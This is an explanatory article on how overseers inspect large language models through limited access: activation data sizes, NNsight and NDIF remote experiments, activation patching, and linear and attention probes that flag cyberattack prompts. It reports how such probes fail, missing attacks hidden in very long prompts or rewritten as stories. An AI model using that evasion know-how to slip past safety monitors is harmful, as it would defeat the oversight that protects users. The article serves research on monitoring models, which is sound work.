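# Inspecting large AI models through constrained interfaces

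## What is inside a large model, and what limits an overseer's view of it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, appends it and repeats. Engineers design the training procedure and choose the data, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Reading those numbers one by one explains very little. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens between input and output. It is useful to overseers, the people or bodies that inspect a model to judge how it works or whether it is safe. They include developers' safety staff, academics, outside auditors and government institutes.

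Overseers mostly check a model by testing its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes such tests as fast, cheap and essential in practice. But a finite set of test prompts can't establish which mechanism produced the answers, and a test can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. These limits create interest in looking inside the model, though almost nobody sees all of it. Overseers look through a constrained channel, meaning any route that carries only part of the information because computing power, data transfer, permission or human attention is limited.

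### One forward pass

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) demonstrate their software for experiments on model internals by running the prompt "The truth is the" on the smallest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, better illustrates the problem of scale. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download it, and Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives its full dimensions.

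First, software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 entries. English text comes to about 3.94 characters a token. The four words here are common enough to get one token each. (Software usually adds a marker at the start, which the counts below ignore.)

The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of 16,384 numbers. This is the beginning of the token's residual stream: a running vector that each of the model's 126 layers takes as input and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, set out this way of picturing a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Barez and colleagues write the work of layer ℓ as

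$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, Attn and MLP are the two parts of the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the half-way total with the attention part already added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because every layer only adds, the vector at the end equals the starting vector plus 252 contributions, two from each layer. An overseer who has all of them can ask which ones pushed the prediction one way or the other.

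The attention part moves information between tokens. Each layer of the 405B model has 128 attention heads working in parallel, and each head uses three smaller vectors for every token: a query of its own, and a key and a value that it shares with 15 other heads, an arrangement that saves memory and time. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a number for how much the second token should count for the first. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that sum to one:

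$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the smaller vectors. The head sums the value vectors, weighted by the attention scores, and adds the result to the residual stream. At the final "the", a head might put most of its weight on "truth", which would bring information about the second word to the position where the model has to predict the fifth. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the four-word prompt produces ten attention scores per head, or 161,280 across the 16,128 heads.

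The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, processes each token separately. It expands the vector from 16,384 numbers to 53,248 (the "neurons"), applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 16,384. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts, though the division is loose.

At the end of a forward pass, after the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into 128,000 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. It then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

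The matrices used in these multiplications contain the model's weights, 405 billion numbers that were fixed by training and stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights for a particular input. Replacing "truth" with "answer" changes none of the weights, but it changes the activations from that word onwards.

### How much data a prompt produces

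A residual vector of 16,384 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 32,768 bytes. Saving it after each of the 126 layers takes about 4.1 MB for one token. The token's text takes about four bytes, so the saved vectors are roughly a million times larger than the text.

The table extends the calculation to 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, which the model can accept as a single prompt. The last column assumes a network speed of 60 MB a second, the same as in some of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

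| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits a number | One token | 100,000 tokens | Time to send the 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 4 bytes | 394 KB | under 0.01 seconds |
| Residual stream, once per layer | 4.1 MB | 413 GB | 1.9 hours |
| MLP neurons | 13.4 MB | 1.3 TB | 6.2 hours |
| Attention scores | up to 3.2 GB | 161 TB | 31 days |

Attention scores outgrow everything else because each new token adds a score for every token before it.

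### Four limits

At least four separate shortages can limit an overseer's access to a model, and relieving one does not relieve the others. People often overlook this when they speak of "access" as one thing that an overseer has or lacks.

Computing power is the plainest limit. At 16 bits each, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B occupy 810 GB. Meta trained the model on servers with eight graphics processors of 80 GB each, or 640 GB per server, so the weights alone do not fit on one. A university group with Meta's permission and a copy of the weights on its own disk still cannot find even the most likely word after "The truth is the" without hardware that few universities own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for signs of this limit in 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing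 earns 25%, although far better open models were available by then. They attribute part of the gap between the models studied and the best ones available to engineering and infrastructure. That is plausible, but researchers may also choose small models because they are quicker to work with, and a count of papers cannot separate the two reasons.

Data transfer can be the limit even when computing power is not. Suppose that a data centre runs the model, the owner is willing to hand over everything, and a program rather than a person will go through the results. The residual stream for the short novel, at 413 GB, still needs nearly two hours to cross the 60 MB/s network. Inside the data centre, a single 400-gigabit-a-second link, like those in Meta's training cluster, could carry it in about eight seconds. The limit therefore depends on where the overseer's code runs. This is the argument for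 remote execution, which means sending the experiment to the host computer and getting back only the results. In Petals, a system that spreads a model over many volunteers' machines, a user who wants to alter an activation must instead receive the vectors in the middle of a forward pass, change them on their own computer and send them back.

The obstacle to inspecting closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude is permission. Their commercial interfaces return text but withhold activations and gradients (measures of how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly). The owner already runs the model for its customers, and the data an outsider needs can be small. A single residual vector the size of Llama's is smaller than most photographs, and the answer to a narrow question about it might fit on one line. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may want secrecy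 for business or safety reasons, but argue that a company could host such experiments while keeping its weights secret. Levels of access vary widely, from outputs only to everything inside the model.

A safety team inside the company has the hardware, the data and permission to inspect anything, so its main limit is human attention. Barez and colleagues list researcher time and slow iteration among the main burdens of studying mechanisms. They also note that most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, while worrying behaviour may unfold over thousands. Sparse autoencoders are networks that make activations easier to read by rewriting them as sums of a few more recognisable directions, called features, but they produce millions of these features. At one minute each, reviewing a million would take one person about eight working years.

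### How fast a person can take it in

Neuroscience offers a rough figure for this last limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed most of a century of measurements and concluded that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One of their examples is an advanced typist, who types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the several bits the number of keys would suggest, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. The same typist is much slower at copying random characters, which suggests that typing speed depends heavily on this predictability.

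One token's residual stream holds about 33 million bits. Reading it at 10 bits a second would take 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days, and reading the streams for all four words of the prompt would take five months.

The rate is a round number, and the measurements behind it vary: about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading English, and up to 50 for recognising objects at a glance. At the top reading speed, the 33 million bits for one token would still take eight and a half days. A larger screen wouldn't help much, because the bottleneck is how fast a person can use the information after seeing it. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality video stream at roughly 8 million bits a second, so a monitor could show all 33 million in about four seconds. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry something like 100 million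 bits a second, so the eye could keep up.

### What the raw count leaves out

A good objection to the 38-day figure is that it divides one kind of bit by another. The 33 million bits measure storage, while the 10 bits per second are what remains after removing everything predictable and everything irrelevant to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains the distinction with the same typing example. Pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder does not.

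Taken to its limit, the objection nearly eliminates the problem. The prompt and the weights together determine the activations, apart from rounding, so in information-theoretic terms the activations contain no new information for someone who has both. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, which takes less than two seconds to absorb at the human rate. The activations provide the results of a computation that no person could carry out by hand. The 4.1 MB measures the amount of data to inspect, which can be far larger than the amount of information an overseer could learn from it.

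Any given question may also concern very few of the numbers. In the demonstration with "The truth is the", Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues forced three neurons in one layer to a high value at the last token, and the model answered "lie" instead of "truth". That smaller model has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, so they changed three of 458,752 values at that position. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that some features in two language models occupy only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which early layers write to and later layers read from. One such subspace in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has three dimensions. These are selected cases, and they do not establish that everything of interest is so compact. Forcing three neurons can also change an answer even if the model does not normally rely on those neurons to produce it. Still, most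 of the 33 million bits are probably irrelevant to most questions.

But somebody had to know which three neurons to change. If only a small part of the record matters, what an overseer learns depends on who picks that part and when.

Zheng and Meister open with the game of Twenty Questions, in which 20 well-designed yes-or-no questions can identify one object among about a million. An overseer can therefore learn a lot through a slow channel if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, but designing such questions requires some idea of what the candidates are. An overseer checking for a known fault has that idea, while one looking for a fault that nobody has described yet may use all 20 questions on the wrong candidates. The result also depends on who chooses the questions. A company that selects which activations to release can leave out unfavorable ones without falsifying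 anything, and a well-meaning engineer who decides what a dashboard displays can do the same by accident.

Choosing what to record before a run takes few resources but covers only the questions that somebody foresaw. Choosing afterwards requires a full record, which soon becomes too large to store. Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Saving the residual stream for all of them would take 64 exabytes, about 270 times the 240 petabytes of storage that Meta describes for the training system. An overseer can instead recompute the activations on demand, but only if somebody has kept the weights and the exact prompt and lets the overseer run them. Otherwise, any activations that weren't saved during the original run are lost.

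## Running the experiment where the model is

To recompute activations on demand, an overseer needs a computer that already holds the weights and will run the overseer's code. A group at Northeastern University offers this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Researchers write an experiment with the group's Python package, NNsight, and the group's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs it on a supercomputer that keeps large models loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built both, call this method deferred remote execution, meaning that the code describes an experiment and a remote machine runs it later.

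### How the code reaches the model

Their demonstration on "The truth is the" comes down to three lines, given here with slightly different names:

```python
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    scores = model.output.save()
```

Here `model` is Llama 3.1 8B, and `down` is the last matrix of the MLP in layer 16, which takes the neurons' activations as input. (Layers are numbered from zero, so this is the seventeenth of 32.) The second line sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token. The third line marks the model's output scores for return.

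This is ordinary code for PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write neural networks, but Python does not run the model when it reaches these lines. The researcher's laptop holds only a skeleton of Llama, with the name, shape and number type of each part but no weights. `down.input` is therefore a placeholder for a value that does not exist yet. Each operation on a placeholder adds a step to a plan and produces another placeholder. At the end of the indented block, the finished plan is an intervention graph, a data structure that lists the internal values to read or change during a forward pass. Because the skeleton includes the shapes, NNsight can test the plan on dummy arrays and catch some mistakes, such as two arrays whose sizes do not match, before the laptop sends anything.

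Setting `remote=True` sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF as text. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is split across many graphics processors, each holding a slice of the weights, and every processor receives the whole graph. When the forward pass reaches the chosen MLP, the server runs the part of the graph attached to that point, overwrites the three neurons and continues the pass with the altered values. If the array is split across processors, NDIF assembles it, applies the change and splits it again. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this alternation between the model's steps and the researcher's steps interleaving.

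To save memory, the server deletes each intermediate value once no remaining step needs it. Calling `.save()` on a value prevents its deletion, and the server returns only saved values. The laptop then finds that "lie" has the highest score at the last token.

At 16 bits each, the scores for four tokens across a 128,000-entry vocabulary take up about 1 MB. If the researcher moved the search for the highest score inside the block, the server would return a single token ID instead. So remote execution saves data transfer only if the researcher reduces the data on the server. A researcher who calls `.save()` after every layer still has to download every layer's output.

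### Getters, setters and loops

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues define the intervention graph with a little graph theory. They treat the model's own computation as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, in which the nodes in $V$ are values, the nodes in $A$ are operations, and each arrow in $E$ connects a value to an operation or an operation to a value. An experiment has values $V'$, operations $A'$ and arrows $E'$ of its own, and two further sets of arrows connect it to the model:

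$$G \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad S \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $G$ are getters, each of which carries a value out of the model into an operation of the experiment. The arrows in $S$ are setters, each of which carries a value from the experiment into one of the model's operations, where it replaces the original. In the example, a getter takes the neuron values out of layer 16, the experiment overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the edited list to `down`. Another getter reads the final scores.

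The combined graph must not contain a cycle. If an experiment computed something from a value and fed the result into an earlier operation that helped produce that value, the value would depend on itself and the pass could never compute it. A researcher can therefore use a value from layer 5 to change layer 20 in one pass, but not the reverse. Changing layer 16 and then reading the final scores is fine, because nothing from the scores flows back into the model.

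Using a value from a later layer to change an earlier one takes two passes through the model. NNsight can send several passes as one request, called a "session", so that a later pass can use values from an earlier one without sending them to the laptop and back. Researchers can also train small networks inside a session, next to the large model, and download only the finished result.

### Activation patching

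Setting a neuron to 10 is a crude test because the model might never produce that value on its own. Activation patching avoids this problem by replacing the neuron's value with one from another run of the same model. Researchers can then see what the replacement changes.

As an example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run Llama 3.1 8B on two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". After layer 5, they copy the residual vector (4,096 numbers) at the last token of "Colosseum" over the one at the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

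They leave every other vector at that layer alone, and the prompt still contains the word "Louvre". So by layer 5, that one position holds enough information about the landmark to determine the city. The swap doesn't show whether the vector already contains "Rome" or only something like "Colosseum", which later layers use to look up the city. A researcher can narrow this down by repeating the swap at every layer and token. With 32 layers and roughly a dozen tokens, that takes under 400 runs, and each run needs to return only one number, such as the difference between the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

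### Who shares the model

Researchers could run experiments on large models before NDIF existed, and the older arrangements explain most of its design. The usual one is an allocation on a high-performance computing (HPC) cluster. A university lends a researcher some machines for a few hours, and the researcher loads a private copy of the model onto them. The activations stay on those machines, but nobody else can use the processors during the allocation, even when they are idle.

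Anthropic built a tool for studying models too large for a single machine, described in *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A researcher launches a server for a chosen model and sends it Python functions, each attached to a named point in the network. A function can save, change or summarise the values at that point on the server. The team considered recording everything for later examination but decided it would produce too much data. In one typical job, they ran up to millions of training examples through a model and kept only each neuron's strongest activations and the tokens that caused them. They estimated that returning the full activations for each example would have made such work orders of magnitude slower.

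Garcon runs any Python code a user sends it, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider sharing a server unsafe and write that each user needs a separate copy of the model. Elhage and colleagues, however, write that several users can share a server because it stores each connection's saved data separately. The two accounts are compatible if safety depends on who the users are. Colleagues in one company can trust each other not to tamper with a shared model, but a public service cannot assume that strangers won't.

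Petals avoids the problem because researchers alter activations on their own computers. But they have to download the vectors and upload them again, so traffic grows with the length of the prompt. For the four-word prompt "The truth is the", one layer's vectors in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 131 KB, and sending them both ways is quick. For the 100,000-token novel, they take up 3.3 GB. At 60 MB a second, the download and upload would take almost two minutes for each layer the researcher changes.

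NDIF runs strangers' experiments on one shared copy by restricting what the experiments can contain. The server accepts only operations on a permitted list and blocks direct access to the weights. Researchers lose less than one might expect, because they can imitate a change to the weights without making one. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, then

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

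so adding $\Delta W x$ to the layer's output has the same effect as editing $W$, and the next user still finds the original model. The block protects users from one another, but it would not keep weights secret. A researcher who sets $x$ to 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else gets back one column of $W$. That reveals nothing new about an open-weight model, though a company hosting a closed one would need further limits.

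| Design | Who shares one copy | Where the researcher's code runs | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cluster allocation | nobody | on the borrowed machines | final results |
| Garcon | colleagues, at most | on the server, without restriction | Python functions out, saved values back |
| Petals | anyone | on the researcher's own computer | a layer's vectors, to the researcher and back |
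| NDIF | any registered user | on the server, from a permitted list | intervention graph out, saved values back |

### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from a standard test in which a model has to work out who receives something. They ran it on eight sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In one setup they loaded the model onto a private machine with four H100 graphics processors. In the other they sent the experiment to an NDIF server with the same hardware, which already had the model in memory. These are four of the eight sizes, with times in seconds:

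| OPT model | Private: load | Private: patch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

The paper concludes that remote execution is faster for models of 3 billion parameters and above, but its figures support this only if loading time is included. The patching itself was slower through NDIF at all eight model sizes. When setup and one patching run are added together, NDIF is already faster at 1.3 billion parameters, at 1.04 seconds against 1.31. The paper also describes communication time as roughly constant, although it was between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds up to 30 billion parameters and 0.85 seconds at 66 billion.

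A researcher usually loads a model once and then runs many experiments, so the comparison depends on the number of runs. With the 66-billion-parameter model, the private machine takes 23 seconds longer to start but is 0.85 seconds faster on each run, so it is ahead from the 28th run. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, loading took 43.6 seconds and each run was 0.38 seconds faster on the private machine, so NDIF would stay ahead for 113 runs. Bundling runs into a session should extend NDIF's lead, because the researcher then incurs the communication delay only once.

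These times don't include waiting. A researcher may queue for hours to get machines on a cluster, while the wait on NDIF depends on how many other people are using it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 people sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B at the same time, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. The service handled requests one at a time at that stage, and the team planned to combine several users' experiments in a single forward pass.

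The comparison with Petals used private copies of both systems on a machine with one graphics processor, over a connection of about 60 MB a second. When only running prompts, the two performed about equally well. For this test, NDIF returned the model's final vectors, as Petals does, although it could have returned just the predicted token. NDIF was much faster at patching activations, because it calculated the result on the server while Petals sent the vectors out and back. NDIF's builders ran the comparison themselves, but the result is what one would expect from the two designs. Petals' developers also intended it mainly for running prompts.

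Speed is probably a weaker argument for NDIF than sharing hardware. A private allocation reserves four expensive processors for one person, who spends most of a working day thinking about results rather than producing them. A shared copy of the model can serve somebody else during that time.

### NDIF and eDIF in use

NDIF has grown from a research prototype into a public service. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it runs on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer supported by the US National Science Foundation, and is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* mentions more than 100 universities and labs but doesn't give a count of active users. The models it displays are Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's sign-up page also lists its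 DeepSeek-R1 models. Users can have other open models loaded on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

The software has changed since the paper. The NDIF team maintains the package, which had reached version 0.8.4 by late 2026, according to its package page, *nnsight* (2026). Researchers now write their changes in the order the model will reach them, and each line receives the real array when the forward pass gets there. The package also works with vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly, and comes with instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code, so a language model can write the experiments.

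Developers name the parts of their models differently. The layer called `transformer.h[6]` in GPT-2 is `model.layers[6]` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. *NDIF*, a conference abstract from the Northeastern group, presents NNterp, a companion package that standardises common techniques across models, and Workbench, a website where people who do not program can run experiments.

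*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller European counterpart to NDIF. The team installed NDIF's software on a server at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and opened it to outside researchers from 12 May to 25 June 2025. Of 29 applicants, they accepted 16, from seven countries. The server had eight graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 used five, an 8-billion version used two, and GPT-2 used the last.

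The experiment used the smallest version of GPT-2, whose 124 million parameters fill about half a gigabyte even at 32 bits each. The rest of the processor's 48 GB went unused because the software could not place two models on one processor. It is therefore easier to share a model among users than to share a processor among models, which matters if overseers want to compare many models rather than study one.

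Use peaked at more than 700 requests in a day. The server mostly handled the load, although it froze at times, and models spread over several processors occasionally crashed. Participants rated it 4.2 out of 5 for getting started and ease of use. About half of those who answered estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. These fractions would fit just six respondents, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, so the ratings are weak evidence.

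Participants chose to download a lot of data even though they could leave it on the server, and some complained of waiting up to 30 minutes for activations. The system did not yet support training sparse autoencoders on the server, and such training needs activations from a great many tokens. Participants asked for compressed results and a way to chain steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then running a classifier on them. The original design already allows some of this, so part of the problem may have been that participants were unfamiliar with the system.

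Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the system on a supercomputer at the university in Erlangen. They got its main parts working on AMD processors with modest changes. The cluster's fixed time limit on each job caused more trouble, because a service like NDIF has to run continuously. Such limits make it harder to turn existing academic supercomputers into shared inspection services, even where they have enough processors. At the end of the pilot, the Ansbach group planned to keep its server running for selected users and was negotiating for access to newer H200 processors in Heilbronn.

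### How much of the compute limit is left

A researcher needs little computing power of their own to study an open-weight model that NDIF hosts. A laptop is enough to patch activations in Llama 3.1 405B. But somebody else has to own and run the hardware the model needs, and open models have kept growing.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6*, an open model from 2026, has 1 trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* (2026). At 16 bits per parameter, K3's weights would take up 5.6 TB, about seven times as much as those of Llama 3.1 405B, though storing them in fewer bits would reduce this. An NDIF design document outlines how requests from several users would run on a trillion-parameter model, but the largest model on NDIF's home page is still Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

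K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It splits much of each layer into 896 sub-networks, called experts, and activates only 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts. It also complicates experiments, because a neuron in a skipped expert has no activation to read for that token.

NDIF doesn't help with closed models unless their owners adopt something like it. With open models, a researcher still has to find the right place to look. A remote patching request took one second in the benchmark. At that speed, patching the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, at a single token, would take a little over five days, which is tedious but possible. But the "lie" example changed three neurons together, and there are about 16 quadrillion ways to choose three. Trying them all at the same speed would take about 500 million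 years.

Researchers have shortcuts for this kind of search. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include code for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of many replacements at once. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, such as the score for "lie" minus the score for "truth", then replacing an activation $a$ with $a'$ changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

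One backward pass supplies the gradient for every neuron. The server can rank all 458,752 neurons by estimated effect and return the top 20, which the researcher then tests with actual patching. The formula assumes that $m$ changes linearly with $a$, so it can miss neurons whose effect appears only after a large change or in combination with others.

Users of remote execution therefore don't have to know in advance which neurons matter. A search can locate them, but users must supply one or more prompts and a number to measure. An overseer who suspects that a model hides its knowledge of a particular subject can supply both, but one who wants to find anything worrying has no such number. Running a broad set of prompts and saving general statistics may turn up a lead, as Anthropic's lists of strongest activations can, but only if somebody has chosen suitable statistics.

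## Probes: cheap readings from a running model

Sometimes an overseer knows what to look for and wants to check every prompt a model handles. For example, a company might want to catch customers who use its model to prepare cyberattacks. It can do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to answer one fixed question from the model's activations. The model computes these activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

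### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores an activation by how strongly it points in one direction. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this with an imaginary three-neuron model. The model's activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes text about cats in various contexts, and these three numbers define a direction for cats. To score a new activation, a researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. An activation of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.585, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08.

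Averaging is a rough way to find the direction, because the average includes whatever texts about cats share with all other texts. Researchers usually train the probe on labelled examples instead. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind did this to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, they take the activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from one layer near the middle of the model. Their simplest probe computes

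$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f+b)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as one activation vector and $b$ is a constant. The second formula turns the average score into a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the large model alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so as to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where the label $\ell_i$ is 1 if prompt $i$ is an attack and 0 if it is harmless. This loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. For a new prompt the probe returns $p$, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the prompt or passes it on for review.

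Each residual vector in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers, so a linear probe on one vector needs 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 33,000 operations per token. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token. For the 405B model, that is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, some 25 million times as many as the probe needs. Probing the residual stream after all 126 layers would still add only about one part in 200,000 to the model's computation.

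The alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe also returns very little data, one number instead of the 4.1 MB the residual stream takes up for each token.

### What a good score shows

When a probe separates attacks from harmless prompts, three claims each need their own evidence: that the information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that the probe will work on new inputs.

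Researchers have to test a probe on prompts outside its training set to show that the information is present. A linear probe with 16,384 weights and a constant can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, on up to 16,385 prompts, so a perfect score on the training prompts may not be evidence that the information is there. A good score on new prompts shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. If the score is bad, the model might still represent the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

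A model may not use the information a probe finds in its activations. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who directs NDIF, distinguishes between what information a network's internal patterns contain and how that information affects its decisions. A probe only reads the activations, so it cannot show what would happen if they were different. Testing that requires an intervention such as activation patching.

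In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied open models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a probe found such knowledge, that would show that it was still in the model, but not that the model was using it to answer questions.

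To see how well probes work on new inputs, Kramár and colleagues trained them on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens for ordinary traffic. They made long attacks by inserting harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of code. The table gives error rates for three of their probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job.

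| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

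The linear probe that detected 86% of short attacks missed nearly all the long ones because it averages its token scores over the whole prompt. If the 200 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and the 900,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code with no attack.

The information was still in the activations. The probe in the second row has the same training and differs only in how it combines the tokens' scores. It keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and takes the highest value that average reaches. This catches nearly all the long attacks. But a long prompt also contains many more harmless passages that could push the average over the threshold, so the probe flags far more ordinary long prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

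Kramár and colleagues selected the attention probe in the third row for further experiments. It learns how much weight to give each token, averages the tokens' scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Training a probe directly on long prompts instead also worked in their tests, but it took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory.

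Even the selected probe handled only some kinds of new input well, so a test on one kind is weak evidence of how it will do on another. When the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### Why a busy model is hard to read

A probe takes little compute to run, but getting the activations it reads may be difficult. Companies run models for customers with programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which serve many requests at once. Much of these programs' speed comes from design choices that make it harder for an overseer to get the activations.

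A graphics processor carries out a forward pass as a long series of small programs called kernels. Normally the computer's main processor has to start each one, which causes delay. Serving software avoids this by recording the whole series once and replaying it as a unit, called a CUDA graph. The recording fixes the size and memory address of every array. An overseer can't run a Python function after layer 16 during the replay, because the main processor can't run code between the recorded kernels.

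Mixed batches also complicate probing. To keep the hardware busy, the software joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and makes a new list for each forward pass. It may also split a long prompt over several passes. The 500th row of the list could belong to one customer in one pass and another in the next, so a probe needs a record of which tokens belong to whom.

When a model is split across several graphics processors, a probe that reads only one of them at the wrong point in a layer gets an incomplete vector.

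Attention scores are the worst problem because the software never stores them. Most serving programs use FlashAttention, a fast method that calculates attention in small blocks inside the processor's on-chip memory and discards the scores as it goes. This saves a lot of memory, since the scores for a 100,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 405B would fill 161 TB, but an overseer who wants them has to compute them again.

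### ORIGAMI

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) presents a system that runs probes and similar tools inside vLLM while preserving its speed. The paper surveys 20 published methods and describes each by whether it reads or changes activations, at which layers, at which point within a layer, and under what condition. A developer specifies these properties in a few lines of Python. ORIGAMI then inserts the necessary kernels into the model before vLLM records the CUDA graph, so the kernels replay as part of the graph.

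One of their examples makes a model refuse certain requests. At layer 12, a kernel compares the activation with a vector that represents the kind of request to refuse. If the two are similar enough, other kernels add a "refusal" vector at layers 15 to 23. Adding a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour is called steering.

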